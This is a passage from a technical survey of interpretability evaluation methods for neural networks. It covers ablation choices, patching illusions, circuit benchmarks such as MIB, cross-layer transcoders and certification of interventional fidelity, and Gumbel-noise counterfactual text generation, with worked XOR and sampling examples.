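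Despite the part-of-speech result, the other layers contain plenty of grammatical information, but much of it is already in the embeddings, so a probe's success on those layers is no evidence that they computed it. The location test keeps the trained embeddings for this reason. Randomising only some layers, or using a partly trained network, would test something different, so a researcher needs to report which null she used. Even if a probe beats the null, its success does not show that the network uses the information.

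Sparse autoencoders face the same difficulty. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to judge where the feature was active. In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the randomised versions as for the trained one. Scores were near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word received a new random embedding. The trained versions had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

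Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed those parts at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest on activations from real language models. The restricted autoencoders explained 79% of the variance and scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 85% and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Loss recovered does not help compare trained and randomised networks because, as Heap and colleagues note, a randomised network predicts text very badly with or without the reconstruction. They had more success measuring how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, features in every layer tended to respond to only one or a few tokens.

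## Measuring agreement under interventions

A researcher measures agreement at level 2 by making corresponding changes in the network and the proxy and comparing the results. With full access to the weights, each test takes only a few runs. Deciding which changes to make is harder, because a proxy can match the network under one kind of change but not another.

### The procedure

1. Choose a distribution over inputs and a family of interventions, with a rule for sampling from it. For example, ablate one attention head picked at random.
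2. Translate each intervention on the network into one on the proxy, using an alignment map fixed before the test.
3. Run both systems on the same input, first unaltered and then with the intervention. If either system draws random numbers, reuse the same draws.
4. Measure how much the intervention changed each system's output, and compare the two changes.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and interventions, then report the average disagreement and the worst cases.

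The usual measure of a change is the *indirect effect*, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here z is a component, z₁ is its ordinary value on input x, z₂ is the replacement value, and m is a measure of the output. For language models, m is often the difference between two *logits*, the scores that a model computes for possible next tokens and then converts into probabilities.

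Comparing how an intervention changes the network's and the proxy's outputs can give a different result from comparing the outputs themselves. Suppose an ablation lowers the network's probability for the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6 and the proxy's from 0.7 to 0.4. Both probabilities fall by 0.3, but the proxy's is 0.2 lower than the network's before and after the ablation. The proxy matches the effect of the ablation but not the network's output, so it helps to report both comparisons.

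Asiaee writes the score from such a test as

θ = E_{X∼D, I∼Π} [ s(X, I) ],

where D is the distribution over inputs, Π is the distribution over interventions, and s is a score between 0 and 1 for a single test. Statisticians call θ the *estimand*, the quantity that a study is trying to estimate. Two researchers who choose different interventions have different estimands, so their scores may differ even if both are correct, and more data would not bring them together.

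### What replaces the activation

A researcher can ablate a component by replacing its value with zero (*zero ablation*), its average over a set of inputs (*mean ablation*), or its value on another input (*resample ablation*). She either draws that other input at random or pairs it with the original. The table shows what each method does to H1 in the XOR network, where H1 is 1 on a quarter of inputs and the output is 1 when H2 − H1 is at least 1.

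| Ablation of H1 | New value of H1 | Runs with output 1 | Runs with unchanged output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | as before | 1/2 | all |
| Zero | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Mean | 1/4 | none | 1/2 |
| Resample, at random | 0 (probability 3/4) or 1 (probability 1/4) | 9/16 | 11/16 |

Mean ablation does the most damage because H2 − H1 is then at most 3/4, which is too low to turn the output on. We can't say which row gives the true effect of removing H1, because an SCM defines the effect of setting H1 to a particular value, and "removing" it does not specify one.

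With paired inputs, the choice of pair also matters. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". If the paired prompt replaces a name with a random one, the test measures the model's preference for the right name over a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name. *MIB* therefore fixes the pairing for every prompt in the benchmark. It also tests *optimal ablation*, which uses training to find the constant that does the least harm. For H1, zero is already such a constant, because it leaves three quarters of the outputs unchanged and no other constant leaves more.

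A *soft intervention* changes a component's function, but the component still responds to its inputs. If we replace H1 = A AND B with H1 = A, the XOR network's output changes only on input (1,0). *Steering* is usually soft too, since it adds something to an activation or rescales it. Multiplying H1 by −1 changes the output only on (1,1), while adding 1/2 to H1 makes the output 0 on every input. Steering tests are the most relevant to a researcher who wants to use the proxy to control the network, but the researcher may learn little from them about what the component normally does.

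### Activations that the network never produces

Mean ablation sets H1 to 1/4, a value it never takes on an ordinary input, so it tests how the network responds to a state it never enters. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues give this as a reason why several groups prefer resampling, which uses only values that a component takes on real inputs. Resampling can still create a new combination of values. For example, copying H1 from a run on (1,1) into a run on (0,0) produces H1 = 1 with H2 = 0, a combination that never occurs on an ordinary input.

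An experiment by Asiaee shows how much this can matter. The network recognises handwritten digits and has 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each proxy reduces these to a smaller number by keeping some of them or combining them. In each test, Asiaee takes two images and, with probability p for each proxy unit, replaces the unit's value on one image with its value on the other. He then uses the alignment map to make the corresponding change in the network. Fidelity is the proportion of tests in which the network and proxy predict the same digit. These are the results for proxies with 256 units.

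| How the proxy was made | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging units with learned linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Deleting the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Deleting units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At p = 0.5, the hidden layer is a mixture of two images, unlike anything the network or the proxies were trained on. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the low scores mean that the proxies have the wrong mechanism or only that they extrapolate differently from the network.

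Allowing only states that occur naturally would exclude the one combination that distinguishes the XOR network from the alternative with the rule H1 XOR H2. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions, which seems right because it lets readers see how far the agreement extends.

### Components that compensate for an ablation

Suppose attention head P adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. Head Q adds nothing while P is intact, but adds 2 when P is ablated. Ablating P lowers the logit by only 1, so P looks less important than it is. If the researcher also holds Q's output at its original value, the logit falls by 3.

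*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* credits McGrath and colleagues (2023) with naming this kind of compensation the "hydra effect", and classes it as a case of *overdetermination*, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. A well-known example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues (2023) found in GPT-2 small, an early language model, for naming the recipient of a gift. Some of its attention heads contribute little until the researcher ablates the heads that normally supply the name.

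Both figures are correct: the fall is 1 under do(P = 0) when Q can respond, and 3 when Q is held fixed. A proxy that leaves out Q would predict a fall of 3 in both cases, which is wrong when Q can respond. A researcher who ablated components only one at a time might make the opposite mistake and leave out P. Ablating groups of components together reveals the compensation, but she usually doesn't know in advance which groups to try.

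### Patches that act through dormant pathways

Researchers often patch a direction in a layer's activation space instead of a whole component. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a patch can produce the expected output through a pathway that the network doesn't ordinarily use. A network with one input x and three hidden units is enough to show how:

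h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, y = 2·h2 + h3.

The output y always equals x, which reaches it only through h3. h1 also carries x but is *disconnected*, since y does not depend on it. h2 could affect y but is *dormant*, since it is always 0.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, we can patch the sum h1 + h2 while keeping the difference h1 − h2 fixed. The sum and difference are both 1 in the base run, and the sum is 5 in the source run. Setting the sum to 5 and leaving the difference at 1 gives h1 = 3 and h2 = 2. The unit h3 is still 1, so y = 2·2 + 1 = 5, which is the output for the source input. Although this match suggests that the network stores x in h1 + h2 and computes the output from it, patching h1 alone changes nothing, and neither does patching h2 alone, because h2 is 0 in both runs.

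To check a patch, one can split the patched direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, then patch only the first part. If the effect disappears, the patch was relying on a disconnected part to activate a dormant one. Real networks can have many disconnected dimensions. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on what it writes. Makelov and colleagues report examples of patches that rely on disconnected parts in the gift-recipient task and in factual recall.

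In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues objected that this definition of an illusion is too broad because some intuitively good explanations also meet it. They argued that the cases found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The objection has some merit, since a direction that looks dormant on one set of prompts may be active on others. In the small network above, though, the disagreement is easy to settle. A successful patch supports the true claim that setting h1 + h2 controls the output, but not the false claim that the network uses h1 + h2 to produce its ordinary outputs.

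### Circuit scores that depend on the ablation

If a proposed circuit is correct, ablating everything outside it should leave the behaviour intact. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that scores on this test are very sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit, since the ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform.

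The XOR network has the same problem. Under zero ablation, a circuit that keeps only H2 gives the right output on 75% of inputs, while one that keeps only H1 does so on 50%, so H2 looks like the better explanation. But the two circuits score the same under mean ablation (50%) and under random resampling (about 69%). The evidence that H2 matters more than H1 therefore comes entirely from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

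MIB tries to make circuit-finding methods comparable by fixing the ablation and testing each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. At each size it calculates the scaled faithfulness f, which is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full network. It then summarises the results in two ways, with k as the proportion of connections kept:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1.

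The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full network. The *circuit–model distance* (CMD) counts any departure from the network as an error, so lower values are better. A circuit with f = 1.2, which might result from leaving out components that hinder the task, raises CPR but adds 0.2 to the error in CMD. CMD is therefore the better measure of a proxy.

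Because the integral runs over k, circuits with more than half the connections account for half of the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole network would still score about 0.75, since MIB interpolates linearly between the results at 50% and 100%. Random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75. A method would score 0.03 if its circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the connections and everything with 5%.

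Mueller and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small with *edge attribution patching*, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of ablating each connection. The circuits' CMD was 0.03 with values from paired prompts, 0.28 with mean ablation and 0.29 with optimal ablation. However, MIB also uses paired prompts to evaluate the circuits, which favours methods that use the same values. For a fairer test, they trained a network to carry out the task with a known circuit and measured how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one. Mean ablation did slightly better than paired prompts on this test, scoring 0.78 against 0.73.

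Calculating each connection's effect exactly was sometimes worse than approximating it. The exact method had the best score on GPT-2 small, 0.02, but scored 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, another small language model, where the best approximation scored 0.01. On the network with the known circuit, it ranked true connections above false ones 28% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow, which may explain part of its poor results. They also point out that it measures each connection alone, so it can miss what happens when a circuit removes many at once. Compensation is one reason that removing connections together can have a different effect from removing each alone.

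A second part of MIB uses interchange interventions to test whether a method can locate a variable of a hypothesised algorithm. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2 2B seems to compute the position of the right answer before retrieving it. When distributed alignment search was used to locate this position variable, the model matched the algorithm in 79% of interventions, averaged over layers, compared with 56% for selected neurons and 48% for features from sparse autoencoders. MIB keeps only examples that the model answers correctly, so these figures don't cover how the model arrives at wrong answers.

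### Perturbation tests of replacement models

The most detailed interventional tests of a replacement model come from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Each feature in these transcoders reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

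ŷ^ℓ = Σ W^{k→ℓ} a^k, over all layers k ≤ ℓ,

where a^k holds the activations of the features at layer k, W^{k→ℓ} determines what they write at layer ℓ, and ŷ^ℓ is the reconstructed MLP output.

In the first test, every MLP block was replaced with its reconstruction. With 10 million features, the modified 18-layer model gave the same top answer as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports 59% token accuracy for its own cross-layer transcoder. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* reports recovering 82–89% of the performance of ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences. These figures come from different models and measures, and all concern outputs on ordinary inputs.

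Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* to study a single prompt. The model adds back the transcoder's reconstruction errors and freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation factors, which rescale activations between blocks, at the values they had on that prompt. Its outputs then match the network's exactly. This match is no evidence for the features, because the error terms would supply whatever was missing even if the features were useless. They acknowledge that the local model may use different mechanisms from the network, and they test for this by perturbing both.

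In their case studies, they pick a group of related features and reverse the sign of its activations. They insert the altered contributions into the original network over a range of layers, run the remaining layers and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. In one case, they ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. The graph has one pathway that computes the last digit and another that estimates the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 disrupted the first pathway but left the second mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which pathway would change but was less reliable for predicting the exact answer.

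Two choices in the method make agreement easier to find. For the acronym prompt, their first example, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers where each intervention had the largest effect on the output. They also kept the attention patterns fixed during every perturbation. In an ordinary run, changing one feature might alter later attention patterns. These tests exclude that effect, so they measure agreement with a version of the network whose attention patterns are fixed.

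In one broader test, they used the graph to predict how strongly each feature influences another, then ablated the first feature and measured the change in the second. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it would be 1 if the graph ranked every effect correctly but got all the sizes wrong.

Another test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original network, then compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Rescaling cannot bring the error below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 at that cosine similarity, so the proxy's change was roughly the right size and most of the error was in its direction. The errors accumulated over further layers. The direction got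 worse gradually, while the size could become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size.

Larger transcoders reproduced the network's outputs better, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of perturbation effects and considerably worse at predicting their size. This is direct evidence from a language model that improving agreement at level 1 can reduce agreement at level 2. Choosing between these transcoders by output accuracy would have favored one that was worse at predicting the effects of interventions.

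A cross-layer transcoder can also reproduce a network by taking a shortcut, because its early features can write directly to late layers. Consider a transcoder for the XOR network with one feature for each of the inputs (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The first two features each write 1 to H2 and 1 directly to the output. The third writes to H1 and H2. Like the lookup table, this transcoder gives every unit the right value on every input, but its hidden units don't affect its output. Forcing H1 to 0 on input (1,1) therefore leaves the transcoder's output at 0, while the network's output changes to 1.

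Training can favour this shortcut. To keep few features active, Ameisen and colleagues add a penalty that grows with a feature's activation and with the length of its output vectors, concatenated across layers. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2. Two features that each write a vector of length 1 to a single layer have a total length of 2. When activations are small enough for the penalty to grow in proportion, the single feature incurs a smaller penalty, which favours skipping a step that the network really takes.

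Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, and it may be harmless if the later layers only amplify the same signal. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If the network works that way too, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

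### Certifying agreement

Nobody can test every intervention on even a small language model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, ways to choose which heads to ablate. Testing them all on a single input would take about 7 × 10^26 years at a billion tests a second. Ablating each head individually takes 144 runs, and ablating every pair takes 10,296.

Estimating an *average* is far easier, because the sample size needed does not depend on how many possible interventions there are. To estimate the mean of a score between 0 and 1 to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to run

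n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent tests. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 738. The researcher still has to choose which interventions to average over. If she gave all 2^144 combinations equal weight, a typical test would ablate about 72 heads, and she would almost never see one that ablated fewer than 30. The average would then be no guide to what happens when she ablates one or two.

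Asiaee's method, *certified interventional fidelity* (CIF), requires the researcher to declare this distribution and then supplies a guarantee about the average. The formula above assumes that she fixes n in advance. If she keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, they may look good only by chance. CIF instead gives an interval at every sample size, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true average. After 2,000 tests, an ordinary interval from the formula has a margin of 0.03. The simplest version of CIF has a wider margin of 0.07 because its guarantee must hold whenever she stops.

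A more efficient version uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the gambler cannot expect to profit from these bets. CIF rejects a value once the gambler has multiplied the stake by 20 betting against it, since the chance of this ever happening with the correct value is at most 5%. When the scores vary little, CIF rejects wrong values quickly. In Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2 small, the margin fell to about 0.005 after 2,000 tests.

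Those tests concerned circuits for the gift-recipient task. Asiaee copied the activations of a circuit's heads from a run on an ordinary prompt into a run on an altered one, and measured how much of the original behaviour returned. The three-head circuit recovered 96.4% on average, and CIF certified a recovery of at least 90% after 110 tests. A 13-head circuit recovered 97.2%. Asiaee limits each recovery score to between 0 and 1, so a patch that overshoots the original behaviour counts as a full success, whereas CMD would count the overshoot as an error.

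CIF also lets the researcher concentrate on interventions where she suspects a failure. It reweights the results so that the average still refers to the distribution she declared. Concentrating on these interventions helps find failures, but it can slow certification when there are few of them. In one digit-recognition experiment, it raised the number of tests needed from 64 to 131.

As with tests on ordinary inputs, the inputs have to be independent samples, and a researcher who reports the best of many circuits has to correct for the selection. CIF also requires her to choose each intervention before seeing its result. Even then, the guarantee covers only an average. The rival to the XOR network scores 15/16 on random swaps of H1, so with enough tests CIF would correctly certify that its fidelity is at least 90%, although this proxy has the wrong rule.

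Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, aim for a guarantee about every intervention within some limit. Their method, *interventional separation selection* (ISS), starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. It finds an intervention on which two candidates disagree, carries it out on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It repeats these steps until the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention, which can be checked without knowing the true model. If the true model was in the original set and every measured result is exact, the remaining candidates must agree exactly with it on every permitted intervention.

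Suppose the candidates for the XOR network are its own output rule and the rival's, and that ISS may change only one hidden unit at a time. On input (0,0), forcing H1 to 1 separates them. The network then outputs 0, so ISS discards the rival after one test. On input (0,1), H1 is 0 and H2 is 1, so both units must change to reach the state where the rules differ. ISS would stop at once and keep both candidates, because they agree under every one-unit change to that run. The certificate therefore applies to one input at a time and covers only interventions up to the permitted size.

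At best, the number of interventions needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. If an intervention has only two possible results, distinguishing 1,000 candidates takes at least ten interventions in the worst case. Finding an intervention that separates two candidates is computationally hard in general, though it is manageable when each intervention can change only a few variables.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tried ISS on networks that read coloured images of three digits, in which each digit's ink colour tracked its size. The networks made no errors on held-out images, but when a single digit was edited, their answers differed from those based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases. ISS needed 13.6 interventions per image on average to certify what a network was responding to. Every certificate was correct when the right description was among the candidates.

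When the real system is not among the candidates, ISS can issue a false certificate with no indication of the error. Suppose the real system is the lookup table, which computes the XOR output directly from A and B, and the candidates are again the network's rule and the rival's. On input (0,0), forcing H1 to 1 leaves the lookup table's output at 0, so ISS discards the rival and certifies the network's rule. That rule predicts an output of 1 if we force H2 to 1, but the lookup table would still output 0. ISS never tries this intervention because both candidates predict the same output for it.

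Khanzadeh and colleagues saw the same failure in networks that bypassed a unit on which every candidate relied. Twenty random interventions then refuted 69% of the certificates that covered the bypassed unit. Random tests can catch errors that all the candidates share, so they are worth running even after ISS has nothing left to separate.

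## Measuring agreement on counterfactuals

The interventional tests in the previous section run the network and its proxy on the same input, with and without a change. These runs also provide the data needed to compare counterfactuals, as long as the network draws no random numbers and the researcher records each input in full and keeps its result as well as the average.

A counterfactual query combines the results of running the network on the same input under different interventions. A researcher can therefore answer any counterfactual query about the output using the probability of each input and a table of outputs with a row for each input and a column for each intervention. Queries about internal variables can be answered the same way, with a table of their values. If the query comes with evidence about the actual run, the researcher keeps only the rows consistent with that evidence.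 If the evidence includes the input, only one row is left.

A proxy for such a network that is right about every intervention must therefore also be right about counterfactuals. We treat the recorded input as an endogenous variable X and consider a proxy with the same variables that is level-2 consistent with the network. Given X = x, the network's output under each intervention is certain, so the proxy's must be certain too, whatever hidden noise the proxy contains. Two quantities that are each certain have only one possible joint distribution, so the proxy is also level-3 consistent, at least on inputs with positive probability. In the terms of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, level 3 collapses to level 2. The argument would also apply to the two coin systems that agreed on every intervention if U had been recorded.

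Testing every intervention is impossible, so the researcher estimates agreement from a sample, as she does at level 2. She should also run the unaltered network twice on the same input, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, which can change how they are rounded.

### Whether counterfactual claims can be verified

Joshi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, writing that counterfactual claims about language models remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". But one of them, Mueller, had written in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks, because researchers can access every node and fully control the computation. He uses "counterfactual" for any activation that a component would not take on its own, which is broader than level 3, but a level-3 test requires the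 same access.

The two positions rest on different assumptions, including about unrecorded causes. Joshi and colleagues expect the researcher to have to infer these causes. A single forward pass, like the XOR network, has none if she knows the weights and the whole input. But unrecorded causes matter if she can reach the model only through a company's interface, which may add hidden instructions to her prompt or sample the answer at random.

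The other assumption is that the claim specifies a definite change to the network. "Had the activations at layer 5 been this vector" does so directly, but "Had the model recognised the request as harmful" needs an alignment map to specify which activations represent that recognition and what values they should take. Two maps may lead to different answers for the same prompt, and rerunning the network cannot determine which map is right. To determine that, the researcher needs examples in which the concept changes and other things stay the same, which is presumably what "controlled supervision" means. Joshi and colleagues' objection is therefore strong for claims about concepts but weak for claims about specified activations.

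They also leave open when patching gives the correct counterfactual in a transformer, and suggest that the residual stream may cause problems because so many components share it. If the researcher has the whole input and reuses any random draws, a patch that sets specified activations always gives the correct counterfactual for that change. Later components may respond to the patch through the residual stream, but those responses are part of the intervention's effect. Holding those components fixed would be a different intervention, with its own counterfactual.

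Joshi and colleagues place necessity at level 3 because it concerns whether the output on one particular prompt would have been different without certain components. In a deterministic network, a researcher can answer this with one more run after choosing replacement values for those components.

### Averages and omitted inputs

Levels 2 and 3 differ again if the researcher averages over inputs before comparing the two systems. Suppose a network and its proxy answer yes-or-no questions and agree on every ordinary prompt. Making the same edit to one component in both systems flips the network's answer on half the prompts and the proxy's on the other half. Each row of the table covers a quarter of the prompts.

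| Prompts | Both, before the edit | Network, after | Proxy, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | yes | no | yes |
| First half | no | yes | no |
| Second half | yes | yes | no |
| Second half | no | no | yes |

Both systems answer "yes" to half of the prompts before the edit and to half after it. Each also changes its answer on half of the prompts, yet after the edit the two systems disagree on every prompt.

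Let N_i and P_i be the yes-or-no answers of the network and the proxy under intervention i. The averages and the individual cases then obey

| Pr(N_i = yes) − Pr(P_i = yes) | ≤ Pr(N_i ≠ P_i).

The gap between the two systems' averages is only a lower bound on how often they disagree. Systems with equal averages can still disagree on individual prompts, so the researcher has to compare the two outputs on each prompt before averaging.

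Even then, as with interchange intervention accuracy, the score can look too good if the edit rarely changes an answer. If the edit flips the network's answer on 2% of prompts and the proxy's on a different 2%, the two still agree on 96% of prompts after the edit, but the proxy is wrong about every change.

A proxy that leaves out part of the input can also match the network at level 2 but not at level 3, because the missing part acts as noise. Suppose a proxy for the XOR network reads only A and replaces B with a fair coin U. Its rule could be Y = U or Y = A XOR U, the same two rules as in the coin example. Both give the right distribution of outputs for each value of A. But changing A in the network while B stays fixed always flips the output, so only Y = A XOR U gives the right counterfactuals.

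With this rule, the proxy predicts the network's output no better than chance, because it has no information about B. But given that A was 0 and the output was 1, it correctly implies that the output would have been 0 had A been 1, because the observed output provides the missing information about B.

### Sampling noise

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes from the logits. To find out what it would have written if its weights or activations had been edited, we have to reuse the same random numbers. This requires knowing how the program turns random numbers into tokens, which the probabilities alone do not determine.

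Suppose the next word is "Paris", "Rome" or "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that an edit changes these to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. One way to sample is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into a segment for each word, as long as the word's probability, and pick the word whose segment contains a random number. Another is the *Gumbel-max trick*. For each word w, the program draws an independent random number U(w) from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)). It then picks the word with the highest value of

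logit(w) + U(w).

This gives exactly the required probabilities. The table shows which word the edited network would have produced in runs where the original produced "Paris". The last column gives the share of all runs in which the word stays the same.

| Sampling method | Paris | Rome | London | Same word, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random numbers after the edit | 30% | 50% | 20% | 34% |
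| Segments in the order Paris, Rome, London | 60% | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| Segments in the order Paris, London, Rome | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Gumbel-max | 60% | 33% | 7% | 77% |

Every method gives the same probabilities before and after the edit, so the methods cannot be told apart by separate samples, however many are drawn. The order of the segments, which might just be alphabetical, determines whether "Paris" could have become "Rome" or "London". With the order Paris, London, Rome, every run that produced "London" would have produced "Rome" under the edit, even though the edit left London's probability unchanged.

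Oberst and Sontag, who used Gumbel-max for counterfactuals in reinforcement learning in 2019, wanted to exclude such results. With Gumbel-max, one outcome can replace another only if its probability has risen relative to the other's. In the example, every run that produced "Rome" would still produce "Rome".

In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) apply this to whole texts. They turn a language model into an SCM whose exogenous variables are the Gumbel noise for every token at every position. Given the noise, the model always produces the same text. Their method also covers samplers that exclude unlikely tokens, since one can set the logits of those tokens very low before adding the noise.

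They acknowledge that Gumbel noise is a choice and justify it partly by precedent, since psychologists and economists have long modelled decisions as picking the option with the highest noisy score. They also prove that if a sampler works this way, with independent noise from a common distribution, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities. The proof does not rule out other sampling schemes, such as dividing an interval into segments.

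The code that a deployed chatbot runs determines the right noise model. A researcher who has that code and the saved random numbers can reuse them, but if she has only the text, she must assume a noise model. In *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates counterfactual versions of student writing, the noise model is purely an assumption, because students do not choose words by adding Gumbel noise to logits. The recovered noise can still be used there to adjust how closely the new text resembles the original.

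### Recovering the noise from a text

If nobody saved the noise, it is possible to sample noise that would have produced the observed text. Ravfogel and colleagues do this separately at each position:

1. Draw a total score for the observed token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of Σ exp(logit), summed over all tokens. This is the distribution of the highest score.
2. Draw a total score for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, and limited to values below the observed token's score.
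3. Subtract each token's logit from its score to get its noise.

For a language model, the abduction step recovers noise values that fit the original text. Running the edited model with the recovered noise then gives a counterfactual text. If the new text is longer than the original, the extra positions receive fresh noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactuals.

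Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of common edits to the language models GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. For each edit, they had the original model continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens, and then generated the counterfactual continuations. They used MEMIT, which replaces a particular fact by changing weights in the MLP blocks, to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome and, separately, the natural habitat of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Few of the Wikipedia sentences concerned museums or koalas, so a precise edit should have changed almost none of the continuations. But the normalised edit distance between the original and counterfactual texts was 10–15%. Steering the models' activations and training the models to follow instructions changed the texts more.

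They also tested 75 generated sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details often changed too. In one original sentence, Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and in its counterfactual, Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. This may be a side effect of the edit, or the model may associate Rome with popes, in which case we should expect a different founder.

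The distances partly reflect the method, which assigns noise to positions in the text. If the edited model adds one word early on, each later word gets the noise that a different word had in the original text, so small changes can grow quickly.

Testing a proxy in this way would require four texts generated with the same noise, one from each system before the edit and one from each after it. Comparing the two texts from after the edit measures agreement on the counterfactual, and comparing the two from before it shows how much disagreement already existed. The noise model affects both comparisons. If a network had the probabilities from before the edit in the Paris example and its proxy had those from after it, the two would pick the same word in 34% to 80% of runs, depending on the row of the table. Agreement scores for sampled text therefore need to be reported with the sampling method.

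According to *Gumbel Machine*, Chatzi and colleagues (2025) used Gumbel noise to examine bias in language models. Questions about bias naturally concern single cases, such as whether a story would have gone differently if its main character had been a woman.

### Bounds when the noise is unknown

A researcher who does not know the noise model can still work out which counterfactual answers are possible. Suppose a model gives answer y in 70% of runs under intervention x and in 40% of runs under x′. She wants to know how often x is both necessary and sufficient for y, that is, how often the model would give y under x but not under x′.

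Let b be the share of runs in which x is necessary and sufficient for y, and h the share in which the model would give y only under x′. Let s be the share in which it would give y under both. Then

b + s = 0.7 and h + s = 0.4, so b − h = 0.3.

Since h cannot be negative, b is at least 0.3. The model fails to give y under x′ in only 60% of runs, so b is at most 0.6. In general,

max(0, P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x′))) ≤ b ≤ min(P(y | do(x)), 1 − P(y | do(x′))).

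These limits are the best possible without further information, because some noise model reaches each of them.

| Relation between the two outcomes | y only under x | y only under x′ | y under both | y under neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to x never removes y | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Independent | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| As opposed as possible | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

With only two possible answers, Gumbel-max always gives the first row, so anyone who uses it implicitly assumes the lowest possible value of b. Assuming only that the two outcomes are not negatively correlated puts b between 0.30 and 0.42. More samples would make the estimates of 0.7 and 0.4 more precise, but they would not narrow b's full range of 0.3 to 0.6.

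The position within the interval can matter a great deal. Wu and Wang describe two groups of patients. In both, 40% would survive without a treatment and 60% with it. In one group, the treatment saves 20% and harms nobody. In the other, it saves 50% and kills 30%. The average effect is the same, but few doctors would consider the treatment equally safe for both groups.

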